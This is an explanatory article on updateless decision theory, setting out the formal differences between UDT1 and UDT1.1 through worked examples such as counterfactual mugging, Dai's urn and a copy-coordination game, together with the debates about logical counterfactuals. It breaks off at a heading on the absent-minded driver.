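# Formal versions of updateless decision theory: UDT1, UDT1.1, proof-based and modal UDT, UDT2 and later sketches

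## The problem that updateless decision theory was meant to solve

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of proposals about how an agent should choose among its options. Under the usual approach, an agent takes in the evidence, revises its beliefs, and picks the option with the best expected result according to the revised beliefs. UDT omits the revision. The agent weighs its options by the beliefs it held before any evidence came in, over all the situations it might have faced, and uses the evidence only to work out which of those situations it is in. The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, and he and others have rewritten it several times since. The versions differ in what the agent chooses and in how it works out what would follow from each choice.

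### Two puzzles about a predictor

The older of the two puzzles behind UDT is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor studied the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. In the LessWrong literature, this predictor is called Omega and is stipulated to be honest and almost never wrong.

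Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would bring about. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever those contents are, so a causal agent takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by how good the news would be that one had taken them. If Omega is right 99 times in 100, then the expected winnings are $990,000 given one-boxing and $11,000 given two-boxing, so an evidential agent takes one box. In symbols, with *a* for the option, *o* for what the agent has observed and *U* for utility:

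- CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[*U* | do(*a*), *o*]
- EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[*U* | *a*, *o*]

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, in which one imagines setting *a* from outside and cutting the links from its usual causes.

Philosophers have argued for decades about the difference between those two lines. UDT starts from the *o* that both lines contain. A second puzzle, which Vladimir Nesov published in March 2009 as *Counterfactual Mugging*, shows why the *o* matters. Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking the agent for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates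 that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum universe, so the agent can't take comfort in another branch collecting the prize.

Before the toss, being an agent who pays is worth $4,950 in expectation, and being one who refuses is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point because they have conditioned on tails. Heads now has probability zero, so the $10,000 no longer adds to the expected value of paying. It therefore makes no difference how the agent thinks its choice is connected to Omega's prediction, since the prediction affects the payoff only if the coin lands heads.

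The same agents answer differently if asked beforehand. An evidential agent agrees to pay because it treats its own decision as good evidence of what Omega will predict. A causal agent also agrees, provided it can commit itself before Omega examines it. Once Omega has scanned it, the causal agent regards the prediction as settled and refuses, even if the coin hasn't landed yet. An agent can still reach the paying answer within CDT or EDT if it thinks it may itself be the simulation that Omega is running to make the prediction. The standard statement of the puzzle assumes that the agent gives this possibility no weight.

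Economists call this kind of conflict dynamic inconsistency. An agent offered the chance to commit early strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. A familiar cause is impatience. Someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks will clearly prefer the $200 when both dates are a year away, and that preference weakens as the dates approach. A better discount rule fixes this, but it doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, where the agent's tastes never change and the reversal comes entirely from learning how the coin fell. An agent that can foresee such reversals has a reason to bind itself in advance, or to rewrite its own decision procedure if it is a program that can do so. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor argues in *UDT1.01* (2024) that this gives anyone designing an AI a practical reason to care, because work on a procedure that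 the AI will predictably discard is wasted.

Not everyone accepts that the earlier judgement should override the later one. In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader argued that if you want to be the sort of person who pays in that situation, you should pay when it arises. Another replied that the coin has already landed, the agent is already on the losing side, and without repetition the $100 buys nothing. The first reader assumes that the earlier point of view has authority over the later one, which is more or less the point in dispute.

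A cleverer objection in the same thread does not dispute that authority. It introduces No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, then with Nesov's stakes a payer expects $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a refuser expects $10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only while *p* is below about a third. No-mega remains relevant even after Omega appears, because dismissing No-mega would require an update, which the payer does not make. Agents that don't update have to keep using the probabilities they started from, and any theory of this kind needs some account of where those come from.

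### What should the algorithm be?

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai approached the problem by asking the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to return a string Y, and the problem is how it should choose Y. "Run S" doesn't answer this, because the question is what S should be.

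On this view, the agent chooses the output of S, which may run in many places. An exact copy of the agent runs S, and so does Omega if it predicts by simulation. S returns the same output wherever it runs on input X, so the agent's choice of that output affects what happens in all those places. Dai called the effects on programs that call S the computational consequences of the choice. He then widened the class to logical consequences, which include effects on programs that never call S. For example, another routine S′ might always give the same output as S, agree with S only on certain inputs, or return just the first bit of S's output. A predictor that reasons about the agent without simulating it step by step could be running such a routine.

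AlephNeil's LessWrong post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) presents the same idea as a game tree. If there is no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically, then one can replace the point in the tree where Omega predicts with a point where the player moves, with the same information as at the real decision. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a game in which the player acts on both sides of the coin toss and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Paying costs $100 on one side and earns $10,000 on the other. This removes most of the apparent paradox, but only for readers who accept the premise about automata.

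### The vocabulary, in one small example

A machine tosses a fair coin. It lights a red lamp on heads and a green lamp on tails, and the agent, who sees only the lamp, presses a left or a right button. Two short programs describe everything that can happen:

- P1: light the red lamp; pay $1 if S("red") is "left".
- P2: light the green lamp; pay $1 if S("green") is "right".

The *input* is everything the agent has observed and remembers, here "red" or "green". The *output* is its decision, "left" or "right". P1 and P2 are *world programs*. Each represents a possible universe and may call the agent's algorithm S as a subroutine. Dai proposed treating the physical universe itself as a program that contains S. The *prior* is the weight the agent gives each world program before receiving any input, here one half each. An *input-output map*, or *policy*, assigns an output to every input the agent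 might receive. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) writes it as a function *f* from the set of inputs to the set of outputs. With two inputs and two outputs there are four such maps, and the best one here is "left on red, right on green".

In this game, the agent makes the same choice whether or not it updates. An ordinary agent that sees red sets the probability of P2 to zero and presses left. An updateless agent keeps the probability of P2 at one half and also presses left. P2 never calls S on "red", so its outcome is the same whichever button the agent picks and doesn't affect the comparison.

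The problem becomes a version of counterfactual mugging if P2 also pays a further $10 when S("red") is "right". The machine can check this by running S on "red", an input that the agent in P2 never sees. An agent that sees red and discards P2 still presses left to get $1 in P1. An updateless agent presses right, because a half chance of $10 is better than a half chance of $1.

According to AlephNeil's post, a player can update at each step and solve a game backwards from the end so long as the game contains only chance events and the player's own moves, and the player forgets nothing. This method can fail when something in the game responds to what the player *would* do in a given state of information, whether or not the player ever reaches that state.

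### Two ideas that come apart

UDT combines two departures from CDT, and an agent could adopt either without the other.

One is to leave out the conditioning on *o*. The agent still uses its observation, since it must know which input it has received to respond to it. As Diffractor puts it, "Observations are for locating yourself". But the agent does not conclude that the other situations have stopped mattering.

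The other departure is to count logical effects alongside causal ones. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Refusing to update doesn't help, because neither copy has seen anything it would gain by ignoring. A copy will cooperate only if it counts the other's move as a logical effect of its own.

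*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) similarly separates the two. It treats functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, as CDT with two amendments: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an action, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. In a version of Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, the first amendment is enough. An updateless causal agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million, because its decision rule is a physical cause of Omega's prediction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the second amendment changes the agent's choice. Timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, has the opposite combination, counting logical effects but conditioning on what the agent has seen. According to the LessWrong wiki's older entry on *Updateless Decision Theory*,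 a timeless agent does not pay in counterfactual mugging.

Deleting *o* from a formula is much easier than defining logical effects, because S is a fixed program with exactly one output on a given input. If that output is "pay", then "S returns 'refuse'" is a false mathematical statement, and it is far from obvious what would follow if it were true. Claims about what would follow are called logical counterfactuals. Dai did not try to define them in 2009. He assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" that would supply the probabilities, and he listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

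Much of the later work tries to put something definite in that gap, while the rest changes what the agent is choosing. The main versions are these, with most of the dates from Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*:

- August 2009, UDT1: the agent chooses the best output for the input it has received.
- February 2010, UDT1.1: the agent chooses a whole input-output map and then looks up its input in it.
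- 2010 onwards, proof-based forms: a search for formal proofs replaces the mathematical intuition.
- January 2011, UDT2: the agent chooses a program to turn itself into, and how long to think before doing so, as Dai explained in a mailing-list message that he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.
- Mid-2010s, modal forms: provability logic replaces the explicit search for proofs.
- October 2017, functional decision theory: Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, have the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output would give the best outcome.
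- March 2024, UDT1.01: Diffractor gives up the guarantee of a globally best map in exchange for an algorithm that an agent with limited computing power might approximate.

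## UDT1: choosing the best output for the input received

The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Dai later labelled UDT1 and some writers call UDT 1.0, needs a list of world programs P1, P2, P3, … and a utility function before it runs. The utility function assigns a number to a whole vector of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩ rather than scoring each universe separately. E1 is a full record of what happens as P1 runs, E2 is the same for P2, and so on.

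Dai used vectors because an agent's preferences about one universe may depend on what happens in another. Someone might badly want a species to survive in at least one universe and care much less about its surviving in a second. Adding up separate scores can't express that. Where the preferences are independent, the utility function reduces to a weight *w* for each program and a utility *u* for that program's own history:

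U(E) = *w*1 · *u*1(E1) + *w*2 · *u*2(E2) + …

These weights are the prior. They belong to the preferences that the designer writes into S, and no step of the algorithm changes them. When an input X arrives, S does the following:

1. It takes a possible output Y and supposes that S returns Y on input X.
2. It looks inside the world programs and uses its mathematical intuition to form a probability distribution P_Y over the vectors of execution histories.
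3. It multiplies the probability of each vector by the vector's utility and adds up the results.
4. It repeats this for every possible output and returns the one with the highest total.

Dai described a brute-force search to keep things simple, and expected a real agent to find the best output in some cleverer way.

The probabilities in step 2 are unusual. If a world program contains no randomness, how it runs is already determined, and P_Y represents only that the agent hasn't worked it out. Uncertainty about which universe is real goes into the weights instead.

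McAllister restated all this with the types spelled out. The designer specifies a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and, for each program P_i, the set of histories it might produce so far as the algorithm or its writers know. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that every P_i would have the history E_i if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. For any fixed X and Y, the values of M are non-negative and add up to 1. The expected utility of an output is then

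EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and the agent returns the Y for which this is highest.

McAllister placed no other conditions on M. It must supply probabilities, but it needn't have access to the source code of the world programs. Even an M on which handing over $100 leaves the agent's balance unchanged would satisfy the definition. A strange enough M can make almost any output rank highest, so the formula alone doesn't predict what a UDT1 agent will do, and every worked example adds an assumption about M.

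### Counterfactual mugging, worked through

Dai's version of counterfactual mugging swaps the sides of Nesov's coin, so that the agent may lose money on heads and win it on tails. He wrote it as one short program that takes the result of the toss as a parameter. Splitting it by result gives two world programs:

- P1 (heads): start with a balance of $100; subtract $100 if S("heads") is "give $100".
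- P2 (tails): start with a balance of $100; add $10,000 if Omega_Predict(S, "heads") is "give $100".

Omega_Predict is Omega's forecasting routine. Dai did not write it out, and left the agent to estimate its accuracy. The agent's utility is half its final balance in P1 plus half its final balance in P2. Suppose that, according to M, Omega is right with probability *p* whichever output S has. Four vectors are possible:

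| Result in P1 | Result in P2 | Utility | M if S gives | M if S refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives, ends with $0 | prize, ends with $10,100 | 5,050 | *p* | 0 |
| gives, ends with $0 | no prize, ends with $100 | 50 | 1 − *p* | 0 |
| refuses, ends with $100 | prize, ends with $10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | 1 − *p* |
| refuses, ends with $100 | no prize, ends with $100 | 100 | 0 | *p* |

Multiplying and adding gives:

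- EU("give $100") = 5,050*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 5,000*p*
- EU(refuse) = 5,100(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 5,100 − 5,000*p*

With a perfect predictor, giving averages $5,050 and refusing averages $100. With one that is right 99% of the time, the averages are $5,000 and $150. Giving has the higher average whenever *p* is above 0.505, so Omega only needs to predict slightly better than chance. At *p* = 0.5, the prediction is no better than a guess, and giving averages $50 less than refusing because there is a 50% chance of losing $100.

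Dai's own condition is more general, since it doesn't assume that Omega is equally good at predicting givers and refusers. He required only that choosing to give raises the probability that Omega predicts giving by a large enough margin, which is one percentage point with these stakes.

The calculation also assumes, as Dai did, that utility equals money. An agent with logarithmic utility would regard a final balance of zero as infinitely bad, so it would refuse even if Omega predicted perfectly.

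An agent that instead updates on "heads" gives P2 a weight of zero and compares its final balances in P1 alone, which are $0 if it gives and $100 if it refuses. Updating therefore reverses the answer, whatever *p* is.

UDT1 can also leave programs out, but on stricter terms. S may ignore a program only if the program never calls S on input X and its behavior is logically independent of S's output on X. P2 fails the second condition even if Omega predicts S's output by analyzing S without running it, so S must keep P2 in the sum.

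M takes the input X as an argument, which makes it hard to see from the formula that the agent doesn't update. riceissa (2019), in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, noticed this and relied on Dai's prose to classify UDT1 as updateless. The formula also permits an agent that does update. One could put the coin toss inside a single world program and choose an M that, on input "heads", gives zero probability to every history in which the coin lands tails. This M is non-negative and sums to 1, so it passes McAllister's test, and an agent using it refuses Omega. To get the answer Dai intended, the designer has to keep uncertainty about the world in the weights, or at least stop M from conditioning on the input.

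### How Bayesian behaviour comes back

Dai used an urn example to argue that an agent that never updates can still handle ordinary prediction, which depends on learning from evidence. The urn holds five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the program calls S on the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball will be red. The score then changes by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that S gave to the colour drawn, so a perfect forecast adds zero and any other forecast lowers the score. A parameter *n*, running from 1 to 10! (3,628,800), fixes the order of the balls, and the agent wants the best average score over all values of *n*.

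According to Dai, S should work out that the best answer is the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left, which is also the Bayesian answer. In his sample run, S's answer starts at 0.5, then drops to 4/9 after a red ball and to 3/8 after another. After all five red balls are drawn, S gives red a probability of zero and loses no points on the three remaining white balls. Its final score is about −7.98.

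To see how this happens without updating, take the moment after one red ball, when the input is "red". All 3,628,800 orders are still on the list with their original weights. In half of them, though, a white ball comes first, so the program calls S on "white" and the answer to "red" makes no difference. The other 1,814,400 orders begin with red. Of these, 806,400 continue with another red and 1,008,000 with a white. If S answers *q*, the part of the total score that depends on *q* is

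806,400 · log₂ *q* + 1,008,000 · log₂(1 − *q*)

and this is highest at *q* = 806,400 / 1,814,400 = 4/9. A Bayesian reaches the same fraction by throwing out the orders that begin with white and rescaling the rest. UDT1 gets it from the maximisation.

The adjustment raises the score by about two points. An agent that ignored the draws and always answered 0.5 would score −10 on every order. The urn has 252 equally likely colour sequences, and an agent that follows the urn's changing composition scores −log₂ 252, or about −7.98, on each of them, so luck did not affect the score in Dai's sample run.

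All this relies on the answer to "red" having no effect in runs where the first ball was white. Counterfactual mugging doesn't meet this condition, because S's output on "heads" affects the balance when the coin lands tails. In UDT1, Bayesian updating is a useful shortcut for problems that meet the condition, but the agent has to check that they do.

Dai added that S could approximate the right predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best one found. This method compares whole functions instead of single outputs, so it is closer to the later UDT1.1 than to the algorithm he had just described.

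### The evidential shorthand

The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a much shorter definition. It starts from the formula for evidential decision theory and, in its own words, "simply drops the observations". With A for the agent's action, this leaves:

UDT 1.0: choose the *a* that maximises E[*U* | A = *a*]

Taken literally, the UDT formula does not include the input, so the best *a* would be the same whatever the agent saw. In the game with the red and green lamps, an agent following it literally would press the same button under both, whereas Dai's algorithm presses left on red and right on green. The shorthand works only if "A = *a*" means "S returns *a* on input *o*".

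*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes a similar point about updateless theories in general. To act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must stop conditioning on its observations and choose a decision rule rather than an action. UDT1 only partly meets this requirement, since each choice fixes the rule's output for one input.

The vertical bar in the shorthand is a bigger assumption, because it stands for conditional probability and Dai's 2009 post doesn't say that P_Y is a conditional probability. The algorithm needs one distribution for each output Y. The evidential reading makes conditioning on "S returns Y on input X" part of the definition, but an agent might instead get these distributions by using a logical analogue of Pearl's intervention, or by searching for proofs, as later versions do.

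Dai, however, prefers this method. In 2019, commenting on riceissa's comparison, he described UDT as originally specified by "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". He found this simpler than the causal approach of functional decision theory, for which he knew of no compelling argument, though he granted that his own approach had unresolved problems. Another commenter, Chris Leong, asked why a puzzle like Newcomb's problem should need logical uncertainty. Dai replied that it is needed just to say what conditioning on an action means. One could treat "I" as a primitive notion in the agent's picture of the world, but he thought this leads to all kinds of trouble. He instead conditioned on the logical statement that certain source code has a certain output.

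Others classify the theory differently. riceissa's table lists UDT1 under logical counterfactuals and reserves conditional ones for EDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* accepts that Dai meant UDT to be evidential but treats it as causal in a logical sense, because UDT's intended notion of dependence looks the same as that of functional decision theory. The paper also notes that UDT seems to differ from an updateless form of EDT on the smoking lesion. In that puzzle, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so taking up smoking is evidence of cancer even though smoking is harmless. Either classification is hard to prove wrong because M is unspecified. Dai's later account is good evidence of what he intended, but the 2009 algorithm would run just as well with another kind of M.

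Conditioning on A is also undefined when A has probability zero, because the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. S is a fixed program, so an agent that is good enough at mathematics could work out that S returns, say, "give $100" on "heads". "S returns 'refuse'" would then have probability zero, and the expected utility of refusing would be zero divided by zero. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein raise this problem for any version of UDT that maximises expected utility by conditioning on what the agent's algorithm outputs. They ask which laws of logic would have to fail for a deterministic algorithm to return something other than what it does return, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. An agent avoids the division by zero if it stays unsure of its own output until it has chosen, but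 the problem of logical counterfactuals remains.

### What UDT1 leaves undefined

Dai flagged most of the gaps himself. The main one he did not present as an open problem was the list of programs, for which he suggested the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse as a default. In this multiverse, every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai reasoned that nobody can rule this out, and that people may in any case have direct preferences about mathematical structures. The designer might then write the utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory, and the agent would in effect try to optimise all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

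This default specifies which items go on the list but not how much weight each gets. Omega and No-mega both exist among all mathematical structures, and whether an agent should pay Omega depends on their relative weights. Dai avoids this question in his example by listing two outcomes and giving each a weight of one half.

A less ambitious starting point is whatever the agent believed early in its existence. Cole Wyeth considers this in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), where the agent makes retroactive commitments from the time it came into being, or from shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. Wyeth argues that the agent can't make all its commitments at that moment because no agent can think through every possible one so early. It has to make some later, once it sees their value, so on this account UDT is partly a theory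 about limited computing power.

In the comments under his 2009 post, Dai tried a variant that takes its starting point from the agent's creator. On input X, it returns whatever the creator would have entered for X in a giant lookup table, given unlimited time and computing power. It pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because an agent that pays is worth more to the creator when the code is being written. One commenter supposed that the creator was a causal decision theorist and that Omega had made its prediction before the coding began. This creator would regard the prediction as settled and enter "give $0" in the table. Dai accepted that the agent wouldn't pay. The variant inherits the creator's decision theory along with the creator's beliefs, so it is a poor substitute for UDT1 unless the creator already reasons as UDT1 does.

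Dai considered the translation of preferences a major open problem, because people's preferences are about the physical universe and the algorithm needs preferences about how programs run. If the designer wants the agent to protect a particular person, the translation has to determine which patterns in an execution history count as that person and what counts as harm. Dai claimed only that if someone found a faithful translation, the agent's decisions would also be good by the original preferences. He acknowledged that his multiverse default requires solving this problem for every kind of mathematical structure.

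The other open problem he named was logical uncertainty, which the mathematical intuition is meant to handle. He separately warned that the use of expected utility here was a temporary placeholder. It isn't obvious that an agent should treat a 50% credence in an unproved theorem the same way as a 50% chance of heads.

Disagreements about M can change what the agent does, as another exchange under Dai's post shows. Two skilled people each design an AI, and the AIs then play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. Dai argued that the designers' decisions are logically independent, so each does best to build an AI that defects. His critics replied that both designers are trying to work out the smart thing to do in the same situation, and that anyone who expects them to reach the same answer already believes their decisions are logically dependent. Dai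 countered with a designer whose brain lesion makes him choose defection without impairing his skill at building AIs. If everyone else's AI cooperated, his would gain at their expense. The two sides could give UDT1 the same world programs and utilities and still get opposite outputs because they would specify M differently, and the formalism doesn't determine which side is right.

M also has to estimate the agent's own behaviour on other inputs. When S runs on several inputs, the value of returning Y on one of them may depend on what S returns on the others, which S hasn't computed yet. The wiki entry compares this estimate with a person's knowledge that they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall. The agent uses its estimate of what it will do to calculate what it should do. UDT1 takes that estimate as given and optimises one output at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with its own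 copies.

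## UDT1.1: choosing a whole input-output map

In February 2010, Dai noticed that his solutions to sample problems did not always match his specification of UDT1. In the solutions, he often talked as though the agent found the best function from inputs to outputs and then looked up its own input. Under the specification, the agent only finds the best output for the input it has received. He had assumed that these separate choices would together produce the best function, because each choice takes account of its logical correlation with the agent's other instances. He then found a game in which they apparently fail to produce it.

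### Two copies that must differ

Omega tells the agent that it has just copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing. The world program therefore calls S on "1" and on "2" and compares the outputs.

Suppose that copy 1 runs UDT1. To evaluate A, it has to work out what S("2") would be if S("1") were A. Dai tried both answers:

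- S("1") = A implies S("2") = A. By symmetry, S("1") = B implies S("2") = B. The copies match whatever copy 1 does, so both options are worth $0.
- S("1") = A implies S("2") = B. By symmetry, S("1") = B implies S("2") = A. Both options are worth $10, so copy 1 might as well take A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also takes A, so they get nothing.

Under the matching assumption, the agent treats a prize it could have won as unattainable. If it makes the opposite assumption, it expects $10 but gets nothing, so the implication it relies on is false.

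Intermediate estimates don't help either. If the agent thinks that, whichever letter it picks, the other copy will pick a different one with probability *r*, then A and B are both worth $10*r* and it still has to break a tie. Any tie-breaking rule gives both copies the same letter unless it depends on the input. The rule "A on odd numbers, B on even numbers" would win this game, but only because whoever wrote it already knew what the copies had to do.

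Some readers explained how they would play. Dai replied that the game wasn't hard and that his own post contained a solution. He wanted to know whether an agent could reach the right answer by considering logical correlation alone.

### Choosing the map first

Dai's solution was UDT1.1, which does the work in a different order. When an input X arrives, the agent does the following:

1. It puts X aside.
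2. It goes through every input-output map it could implement and works out the logical consequences of each for the world programs it cares about.
3. It selects the map with the highest expected utility, using a fixed rule to break ties.
4. It looks up X in that map and returns the corresponding output.

The copy game has four maps:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
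| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two maps tie. Nothing in the calculation so far depends on a copy's number, so both copies face the same tie and break it in the same way. If the rule is to take the earlier map in the list, both select "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B. The copies still make the same choice, but they now choose a plan that assigns them different letters. (UDT2 handles this game differently.)

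McAllister turns UDT1 into UDT1.1 with two changes. The designer must also specify a set *I* of maps that the algorithm may, for all it knows, be implementing. The mathematical intuition M now takes a map *f* in place of an input and an output, so M(*f*, E) is the probability that every world program P_i would have the history E_i if the algorithm implemented *f*. The expected utility of a map is

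EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, E) · U(E)

and the agent returns *f*\*(X), where *f*\* is the map for which this is highest. The calculation doesn't use the input, so the agent can do it once, remember *f*\*, and never calculate an expected utility again.

Because M no longer takes X as an input, a designer can't reintroduce updating through M, as UDT1's formula allowed. M also doesn't have to estimate what the agent does on other inputs, because *f* specifies that. The problem of logical counterfactuals remains, because the agent has to evaluate maps that S doesn't implement. Evaluating them is easy in the copy game, where the world program calls S directly, but much harder when a predictor reasons about S without running it.

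UDT1 and UDT1.1 often agree. Suppose the agent's total utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the agent's output for only one input. The best map then pairs each input with its best output. UDT1 also finds those outputs, provided its M doesn't treat the choice on one input as evidence about the choice on another. Dai's urn, the lamp game and counterfactual mugging all have this form. The copy game doesn't, because its payoff depends on two outputs jointly.

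In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein call this step policy selection and count it and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights in decision theory. Writers disagree about whether functional decision theory keeps policy selection.

### Does UDT1 really fail?

Dai's argument against UDT1 relies on symmetry, which Nesov thought was a mistake. S is a fixed program, so only one of the statements "S("1") = A" and "S("1") = B" is true. The other is inconsistent and implies every statement. An agent that can't tell which is true will assign probabilities to what each one implies, and these needn't be symmetric. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the letters differently, and he could see nothing in UDT1 that did.

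In the same discussion, McAllister constructed an M that does treat them differently. He took the agent's utility to be the two copies' combined winnings and made M certain of the result in every case:

| Copy | Its output | Choices of copies 1 and 2, according to M | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B | 20 |
| 1 | B | B and B | 0 |
| 2 | A | A and A | 0 |
| 2 | B | A and B | 20 |

Copy 1 picks A, copy 2 picks B, and they win. In effect, each copy treats the other's choice as settled. This M meets every condition of the UDT1 formalism, so Dai's game doesn't show that all UDT1 agents lose.

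Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had "chosen the strategies and baptized them with mathematical intuition". Someone free to pick any M can construct an agent that makes the right choice in any given game, or one that makes the worst choice.

McAllister then tried to narrow M down without assuming the answer. He required M to assign probability 1 to a single history for each output, and required the agent to get the utility it expects. He also required M's predictions to stay correct under surgery, meaning that someone changes the agent's output on one input and leaves its output on the other alone. He worked through the cases and found that exactly two M's satisfy all these conditions. One leads to A and B, the other to B and A, and both win.

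Nesov was not satisfied and asked which of the two M's the agent would have and why, if neither was better, M shouldn't be uncertain between them. He thought of M as a general algorithm that works on any world program and gives better probabilities as it gets more computing power. The designer picks the algorithm but not its results in each game. McAllister answered that the designer could choose between them with any arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. But the two surviving M's correspond to the two winning maps, so a designer who did this would be carrying out UDT1.1's tie-break by hand.

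McAllister's conditions also fail to guarantee a good result in other games. Suppose two numbered copies each press one of two buttons. They get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they differ. Under one possible M, each copy is sure that the other will press button 1, so both press it and get the $100 they expected. If someone changed one copy's choice, they would get nothing, as M predicts. This M meets all the conditions, but each copy gets $100 less than it could have. McAllister wasn't optimistic that his conditions would work in general.

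His examples show that the UDT1 formula doesn't by itself make an agent lose Dai's game. Nesov's objection shows that this counts little in UDT1's favour, since the formula also permits agents that lose. Neither of them established what a principled M would do, because nobody had specified one.

### Games without a tie

UDT1 can have trouble even when there is a single best map, not only when maps tie, as in the copy game. In one such game, someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

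Suppose that a UDT1 agent thinks its counterfactual self would choose $20 with probability *q*, whatever it chooses itself. Then

- choosing $20 is worth 20*q*
- choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − *q*)

and $10 is the better choice whenever *q* is below 1/3. With *q* at 1/4, for example, the agent values the $10 option at $7.50 and the $20 option at $5. It reasons in the same way on the other side of the coin and takes $10 there too, so its low estimate of *q* turns out to be right. An agent that expected its counterfactual self to copy its choice would take $20. UDT1 can therefore give either answer, depending on M. UDT1.1 compares the four maps, finds that "$20 on both sides" yields $20 and no other map yields more than $10, and takes $20.

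Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it on LessWrong) discussed the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 with the researcher Abram Demski in 2018. Slepnev pointed out that the tie in Dai's copy game disappears if both copies prefer one of the two winning arrangements. He thought UDT1 still couldn't solve the game, because copy 1 has no obvious way to prove that its output would lead to any particular utility.

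He also offered a game with only one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player would gain by deviating alone. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

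Slepnev had in mind agents that act on proofs. A UDT1 player who hears "press button 1" looks for a theorem saying that if all its instances with this instruction take action A, the utility will be U. It will have trouble finding one because the utility also depends on the other player, who may have a different instruction. A UDT1.1 player looks for theorems about whole input-output maps instead, and can prove that the map "press whichever button the experimenter names" yields $500.

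Demski didn't see why this needed UDT1.1. He thought a player should obey unless it believed that its obedience would make the other player less likely to obey. Even perfect negative correlation would only produce a tie, because a player who obeys wins at least $100 and a player who disobeys wins at most $100. A UDT1 agent that uses probabilities should therefore have no trouble with the game. The game distinguishes UDT1 from UDT1.1 only if the agent needs to derive an exact utility for each option, as Slepnev's agents do. Slepnev preferred that setting because it separates what people know about the theories from what they hope the theories would do.

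They also disagreed about how to describe UDT1.1. Demski thought it selects among equilibria, because the best policy is always an equilibrium but an equilibrium needn't be the best policy. Slepnev thought it makes more equilibria reachable. He cited the game with the $100 and $200 buttons, played by people who have received no numbers or instructions. That game has two equilibria, yet UDT1 finds the better one, because both players have the same input and so one output determines both their choices. Demski replied that UDT1 succeeds here by assuming that the players' choices correlate in a certain way, and that it has no mechanism to ensure it will make such assumptions in general.

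If the players' inputs are identical, Slepnev's game needs no assumption about correlation, because S is a function and must return the same output for both. But two players in separate rooms would almost never have the same input. If Alice's walls are blue and Bob's are green, UDT1 has to guess what it does on a different input, while UDT1.1 makes the selection Demski described. Slepnev accepted that the difference might become less clear if a mathematical intuition replaced proofs, and thought that only a formal account of that intuition could settle the question.

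### The absent-minded driver

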